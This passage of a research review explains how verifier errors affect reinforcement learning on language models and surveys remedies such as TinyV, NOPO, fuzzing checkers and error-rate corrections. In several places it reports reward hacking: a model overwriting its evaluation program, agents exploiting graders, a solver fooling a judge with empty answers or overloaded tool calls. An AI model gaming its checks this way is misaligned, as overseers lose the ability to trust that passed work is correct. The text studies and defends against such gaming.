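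An update can also make a verifier worse. When Tango's verifier began to reject everything, its false positive rate was 0% and its false negative rate was 100%, so its J was zero. Rad and colleagues note that their equation still gives the direction of learning at each moment if the error rates change, but they tested it only with fixed rates.

### How often agents cheat

An agent that can edit files or run commands may be able to change the checker itself. In one experiment that Gupta and Joshi cite, a small model learned to overwrite the program that evaluated its code. It did so in 99.9% of its attempts and truly solved only 1.2% of the problems.

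Models can also pick up this behavior before reinforcement learning begins. In another study, six models first learned to imitate worked solutions, only 1.2% of which contained cheating. Two of the six began to cheat within 100 updates of reinforcement learning, and their true performance collapsed. Without the imitation stage, two of eight models learned to cheat, and their true performance levelled off instead.

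Gupta and Joshi also cite an audit in which scripts graded the results of 13 leading models acting as agents with tools. The agents exploited the grader between 0% and 22.3% of the time, depending on the model.

These rates don't show what in training caused the behavior. Gupta and Joshi found only audits of such graders, and no studies of how they affect training. A high rate could come from checkers that rewarded cheating, examples of cheating in the training data, or too little training against it. To find out which matters, a developer would have to train otherwise identical models with different checkers and then give them the same tasks.

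## What can be done when passing a check does not prove correctness?

The remedy for an unreliable check depends on the kind of error it makes. A second check can recover correct answers that a rule rejects, but it can't stop a solver from exploiting a rule that accepts wrong answers. Gupta and Joshi found that researchers had tested almost every remedy against only one kind of error. Only seven of the studies they surveyed tried a defence against exploitable errors during reinforcement learning.

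### A second look at rejected answers

Answer matching errs mostly by rejecting correct answers, so one remedy is to re-examine what it rejects. *TinyV* (2025), by Xu, Li and colleagues, found that 38.5% of the answers one checker rejected were correct. The team had a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model solve problems from a collection of about 250,000, and kept the final answers that were boxed as required but rejected by a common rule-based checker. Two larger language models then compared each answer with the key, and an answer counted as correct only if both accepted it. The team reviewed 200 of these answers by hand and found one mistake.

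The 38.5% in *TinyV* is a share of the rejected responses, although the abstract describes it as a share of all the model's responses. It is also not the false negative rate.

Differences in wording were the most common cause. For example, the rule rejected "odd" when the answer key was "Any odd number of participants". Differences in formatting and notation were the next most common, such as when the key has the interval (−∞, −5) and the solver writes k < −5.

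These rejections do the most harm on hard problems. If the rule rejects the only correct answer in a group, every reward is zero and GRPO gets no training signal from the problem. Early in one training run, the rule marked every answer wrong on 50% of the problems, while the larger models did so on only 35%.

Xu, Li and colleagues trained TinyV, a model with 1.5 billion parameters, on 159,000 examples labelled by the larger models. It takes the problem, the answer key and the solver's final answer, and outputs "True" or "False". It runs only on answers that the rule has rejected, so it adds only 6% to the time each update takes. The table compares solvers trained with the rule alone to solvers trained with both the rule and TinyV.

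| Solver and reward | HardVerify-Math | MATH-500 | AMC | OlympiadBench | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B, rule alone | 58.6% | 72.4% | 44.6% | 31.7% | 51.8% |
| Qwen2.5 7B, with TinyV | 68.7% | 73.4% | 43.4% | 32.4% | 54.5% |
| Qwen2.5-Math 7B, rule alone | 62.7% | 79.8% | 48.2% | 38.0% | 57.2% |
| Qwen2.5-Math 7B, with TinyV | 69.1% | 80.8% | 53.0% | 37.0% | 60.0% |

Much of the gain comes from HardVerify-Math, a set of 250 problems chosen because their answers are hard to check with rules. On the other three benchmarks, the general Qwen model improved by only 0.2 points on average and the mathematics model by 1.6. The training problems were also ones on which the rule had made mistakes, so TinyV would probably help less on an ordinary dataset.

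### What the second look may let in

TinyV can turn a rejection into an acceptance but not the reverse, so it can lower the false negative rate but cannot lower the false positive rate, and may raise it. Gupta and Joshi point out that TinyV's own false positive rate is unreported.

Suppose, using invented rates, that TinyV accepts 90% of the correct answers it sees and 5% of the wrong ones. If 38.5% of the rejected answers are correct, as in the audit, about 8% of the rejected answers it accepts are wrong. If only 18% are correct, as Huang and colleagues found on one dataset, about 20% of those it accepts are wrong.

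Some of the rescued answers are also debatable. *TinyV* lists 1.3% as a wrongly rejected answer where the key is 1.27%, but 1.3% is right only if the problem allows that much rounding. It also lists "x^1, x^2" where the key has x with the subscripts 1 and 2, though the solver's version would normally mean x and x squared.

A more serious risk is that the solver learns to fool the second model. When Huang and colleagues gave a fine-tuned judge the same job, the solver began to earn reward with empty answers. TinyV may be harder to fool because it gives its verdict without written reasoning, but this needs testing.

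### When only the rejections can be trusted

Many checks test something that a correct answer must have but a wrong answer can have too. Xu, He and colleagues (2026), in *Negative-Only Policy Optimization for One-Sided Verifiable Rewards*, describe such checks with two measures:

- **q_neg** is the probability that a rejected answer is wrong.
- **q_pos** is the probability that an accepted answer is wrong.

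A check is one-sided if q_neg is close to 100% and q_pos is well above zero. The table gives both measures for answers from an untrained Qwen3 model with 4 billion parameters, and the share of all wrong answers that each check caught.

| Problems | Check | q_neg | q_pos | Wrong answers caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ZebraLogic | Format and permitted values | 100% | 73.0% | 34.8% |
| TACO | Public tests | 100% | 64.5% | 87.9% |
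| LiveCodeBench | Public tests | 100% | 24.0% | 89.2% |
| CodeContests | Public tests | 100% | 20.7% | 91.3% |
| OlympiadBench | The model checks its own solution | 95.8% | 46.3% | 12.5% |

A ZebraLogic puzzle gives a list of clues and asks which features belong to which house. The check tests whether the answer has a row for every house and uses only permitted values, not whether it fits the clues. It rejected no correct answers, but 73.0% of the answers it accepted were wrong. The figures imply that out of every 100 answers, the check accepted about 19 right ones and 53 wrong ones, and rejected 28 wrong ones.

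The public tests rejected about nine in ten wrong programs on both TACO and CodeContests. An accepted program was still three times as likely to be wrong on TACO as on CodeContests, mainly because the base rate of correct programs was lower. The model solved only about 6% of the TACO problems, compared with 25% on CodeContests.

The 100% figure for public tests is true by definition, because Xu, He and colleagues count a program as correct only if it passes the full test suite, which includes the public tests. A public test that required a particular function name would still reject valid programs that used another name.

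The model's check of its own solutions has no such guarantee. It is told to reject a solution only for a specific error that changes the answer, and to approve it if in doubt. As a result, it rejected about one in 200 correct solutions but approved seven of every eight wrong ones. Meta-verification, which tests whether reported errors are real, could remove some of the remaining false alarms.

Answer matching isn't one-sided in this sense. In the TinyV audit, q_neg was at most 61.5%, so treating every rejected answer as wrong would have penalised many correct ones.

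### Learning only from rejections

Negative-Only Policy Optimization (NOPO) gives accepted answers no reward and penalises only rejected ones. If c of the G answers in a group pass the check, the loss is

L = (c/G) × (1/G) × Σ ℓ(y_i), summed over the rejected answers

ℓ(y) = (2/β) log(1 + [π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)]^β)

where π is the probability that the solver gives to answer y, π_ref is its probability under the original model, and β is 0.1. The penalty ℓ pushes hardest while a rejected answer is at least as likely as it was originally. The push weakens as the answer becomes less likely, so training doesn't keep suppressing answers that have almost disappeared.

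The factor c/G makes NOPO penalise failures more strongly when more of the group has passed, and ignore groups in which every answer fails. Penalising the answers in those groups would move the solver away from what it wrote without giving it anything better to move towards.

Suppose a solver writes eight answers to a ZebraLogic puzzle. The check accepts six, two right and four wrong, and rejects the other two. GRPO gives each accepted answer, right or wrong, an advantage of +0.58 and each rejected answer −1.73. NOPO does not reinforce the accepted answers and gives each rejected answer a weight of 6/8 × 1/8, or 0.094. The table shows how this weight changes with the number of answers that pass.

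| Accepted | Rejected | Weight on each rejected answer | Total weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0 | None to penalise | 0 |
| 6 | 2 | 0.094 | 0.19 |
| 4 | 4 | 0.063 | 0.25 |
| 2 | 6 | 0.031 | 0.19 |
| 0 | 8 | 0 | 0 |

NOPO is no better than GRPO at separating the two right answers from the four wrong ones. As the rejected answers become less likely, some of their probability may go to wrong answers that pass. But NOPO doesn't directly train the solver to repeat those answers.

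The main results use pass@16, the share of problems that a solver gets right at least once in 16 attempts. The 4B model averaged 46.85% across the five benchmarks before training, 48.93% after GRPO and 52.86% after NOPO.

GRPO improved results even with partial checks. On ZebraLogic, it raised the score from 71.25% to 74.38%, although most of the answers that passed the check at the start were wrong. This fits the formula for J, the acceptance rate for correct answers minus the rate for wrong ones. The check accepted every correct answer and 65.2% of wrong ones, so J was low but positive, at 0.35.

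An earlier method, which gives accepted answers a tenth of the weight of rejected ones, averaged 50.69%. Giving most of the weight to rejections was therefore enough to achieve nearly two-thirds of NOPO's gain over the untrained model. NOPO also needs a check that catches a fair share of the errors. On OlympiadBench, where the self-check caught few errors, NOPO beat GRPO by 0.89 points with the 4B model and lost by 0.45 points with an 8B model.

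### What pass@16 leaves out

A solver gets full credit under pass@16 even if 15 of its 16 answers are wrong. A user would still have to find the right one, and a partial check may not be enough to identify it. The table shows how the 4B model's results on CodeContests change with the number of attempts.

| Attempts | Before training | GRPO | NOPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25.04% | 37.23% | 26.87% |
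| 4 | 33.51% | 40.74% | 40.58% |
| 16 | 41.18% | 43.75% | 50.47% |
| 512 | 51.05% | 48.54% | 66.95% |

For a user who wants a single answer, GRPO is much better. On LiveCodeBench, GRPO scored 29.40% on first attempts, compared with 26.03% for the untrained model and 25.33% for NOPO. NOPO is more useful when there is a good way to choose among answers. The public tests in CodeContests provide one, since only 16.6% of the programs that passed them after NOPO training were wrong. A format check on ZebraLogic would help much less.

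In the main comparison, Xu, He and colleagues also trained and tested on the same problems, though training used only the partial checks. When they trained on CodeContests and tested on three other coding benchmarks, NOPO averaged 29.49% at 16 attempts, against 23.30% for GRPO and 23.66% before training. These results are better evidence for NOPO than the main comparison because they show that its gain, unlike GRPO's, extended to new problems.

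Training a solver for a long time mainly with penalties can make its outputs increasingly random. The team watched for this and used the last version saved before it happened.

### Looking for a checker's faults before training

Some wrong acceptances come from ordinary bugs, which a developer can find and fix before training. Fuzzing is a way of testing software by feeding it many altered inputs. Ray (2026), in *Before the Model Learns the Bug*, applies it to checkers as follows:

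1. Take a problem with a known answer.
2. Generate outputs with particular faults, such as two contradictory answers, and record which outputs are truly correct.
3. Run the checker and a stricter version of it on each output.
4. Inspect every output that the checker accepts and the stricter version rejects.
5. Add a rule that closes the gap, and test again with new alterations.

One of Ray's mathematics checkers accepts an output if the first number in it matches the answer key. In the problem about Beth's cookies, where the correct answer is 6, it would accept "6 seems too high, so the final answer is 5".

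This checker accepted 100 of 120 wrong outputs. Requiring a marked final answer cut the number of wrong outputs it accepted to 28, looking for contradictions made no further difference, and comparing numbers more exactly cut it to zero. A checker for tool calls that looked only for the required fields accepted 437 of 500 wrong calls. Checking the tool's name reduced this to 374, checking the values reduced it to 187, and three more rules reduced it to zero.

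These counts don't show which repair matters most for training. *Wrong the Same Way* (2026) reports that two repairs that removed the same number of errors led to true accuracies up to 38 points apart.

Ray also tested existing software. The Math-Verify library accepted 10 of 60 wrong outputs. All 10 contained the right value but didn't mark it as the final answer, which is a fault only if the task requires a marked answer. A validator for tool calls accepted none of 80 wrong outputs, but only because it couldn't parse any of them. A low false positive rate therefore means little unless the developer also knows how many outputs the checker could parse.

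The evidence for fuzzing is limited. Ray planted the bugs in simple tasks, and a stricter checker that made no mistakes on the generated outputs could still make mistakes on others. The main tests of tool calls and code contained no correct outputs, so a checker that rejected everything would have looked perfect. Ray also didn't train a language model, but a simple search over fixed templates did show the danger of rewarding outputs for passing a check. It earned an average reward of 0.97 on the mathematics task, while only 15% of its outputs satisfied the stricter checker.

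*Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (2026) measures how far several weakened checkers are from the truth before training, then trains a solver against them. Training against one of them reduced the solver's true reward in every repeated run.

Fuzzing finds only the kinds of fault that someone thought to generate, and training can reveal others. *Gaia2* (2026), a benchmark for AI agents, tests its checker with altered versions of known solutions. During reinforcement learning, an agent learned to get past the checker's first version by filling its tool calls with increasingly complex code, which overwhelmed the language model judging them. Adding a style check fixed this.

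Repairing a learned judge may not protect it from new text that fools it. Gupta and Joshi describe a study that trained a judge to reject the text that had fooled it. During later solver training, the average number of false positives fell from 655 to 42, and no runs collapsed because of false positives. But a new search found other text that fooled the repaired judges 8.75% to 31% of the time.

### Correcting for known error rates

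A developer can't repair random errors one by one, but can correct their average effect if the error rates are known. El Mansouri, Izzati and colleagues (2025), in *Noise-corrected GRPO*, replace each reward r with

r̂ = (r − f) / (1 − f − m)

where f is the false positive rate and m is the false negative rate. If f is 0.1 and m is 0.3, an acceptance becomes 0.9/0.6 = 1.5 and a rejection becomes −0.1/0.6 = −0.17. A correct solution passes 70% of the time and so earns 0.7 × 1.5 − 0.3 × 0.17, or 1 on average. A wrong one earns 0.1 × 1.5 − 0.9 × 0.17, or 0. These are the rewards that a perfect checker would give.

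Ordinary GRPO cancels this correction because it subtracts the mean and divides by the standard deviation, which undoes any shift or change of scale. The team therefore either skips the division or divides by an estimate of the spread that error-free rewards would have.

Without the division, the correction only multiplies every advantage by 1/J, so a wrongly accepted solution still gets a positive advantage, larger than before. This strengthens the reward relative to the penalty for drifting from the original model, but it doesn't identify any mistakes.

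To estimate the error rates, El Mansouri and colleagues set aside 20% of the training problems and corrupted half of their correct answers. They then used the correction with existing reward models as judges. The largest gain was on GSM8K, where the score of a Llama model with 1 billion parameters rose from 52.52% to 59.21%. On programming problems, where the judge accepted 53% of wrong programs, the same model's score rose only from 8.55% to 8.68%.

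Some of these differences may be due to chance. By the team's own algebra, applying the correction while keeping GRPO's usual division should change nothing, but accuracy was 72.82% with the correction and 76.47% without it. In a test with artificial errors, the Llama model reached 71.04% with the correction, compared with 65.69% with error-free rewards. Either the correction did more than cancel the errors, or this difference was also due to chance.

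Gupta and Joshi describe another correction, by Cai and colleagues, that needs only the false negative rate, which it estimates during training by sending about 10% of the rule's rejections to a small model. When the rule's mistakes depended on the format of the answer, the score was 31.2 with the correction and 20.4 without it. The correction failed when the answer key contained the model's own mistakes, even when it was given the true error rates.

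Gupta and Joshi found no test of either correction against exploitable errors, for which rates measured before training would be a poor guide.

### Checks that use other evidence

The reward rises both in a healthy run and in one where the solver exploits the checker. Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026) proved in *Verifier Errors in RLVR* that training records alone can't distinguish the two. Suppose two programs pass a set of tests. Both may be correct, or one may fail on an input the tests leave out. The rewards are the same in either case, so training proceeds the same way and leaves the same records, however detailed those records are. A monitor that can find the bug itself avoids this limit because it adds information the tests didn't supply.

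Moya and colleagues audit some of the accepted answers with a check that is always right. Training then makes the wrong answers found in the audit less likely. The method removes any part of this adjustment that would change how fast the overall acceptance rate rises, so the solver has to replace wrong accepted answers with correct ones.

They tested this on a small Qwen model that had to replace the digits in a sequence according to given rules. The checker looked only at the last two digits, and each prompt included a hint with only those two digits correct. After GRPO, the checker accepted 99.4% of the model's answers, but only 2.2% were correct. With audits of every accepted answer, 97.2% were correct, and 95.2% were correct with audits of a random quarter of them.

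This task is simple, and copying the hint is an easy way to cheat, so a few audits can reveal the pattern. Finding errors that differ from one problem to the next would probably take many more audits. Both the theory and the method assume that the checker never rejects a correct answer.

Using a trusted checker occasionally is not always enough. Gupta and Joshi report that in Egashira and colleagues' experiments with planted errors, using a trusted checker every ten updates made an otherwise permanent plateau temporary. Preventing a collapse required using it every two updates, and even then the solver kept producing the trigger.

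A separate check that isn't used in training can also measure the damage. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compares the judge that supplies the reward with a panel of other models, all deciding whether a response meets a list of criteria. With a strong judge, the panel disagreed with the judge on 15% to 21% of the newly credited criteria on medical questions, and this share didn't rise during training. Gupta and Joshi report that it rose from 39% to 65% with a weak judge.

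The panel could check whether responses met the criteria but not whether the criteria were good. When other judges compared whole responses without seeing the criteria, they preferred the untrained model on 78.4% of prompts, even though the strong judge had supplied the reward.
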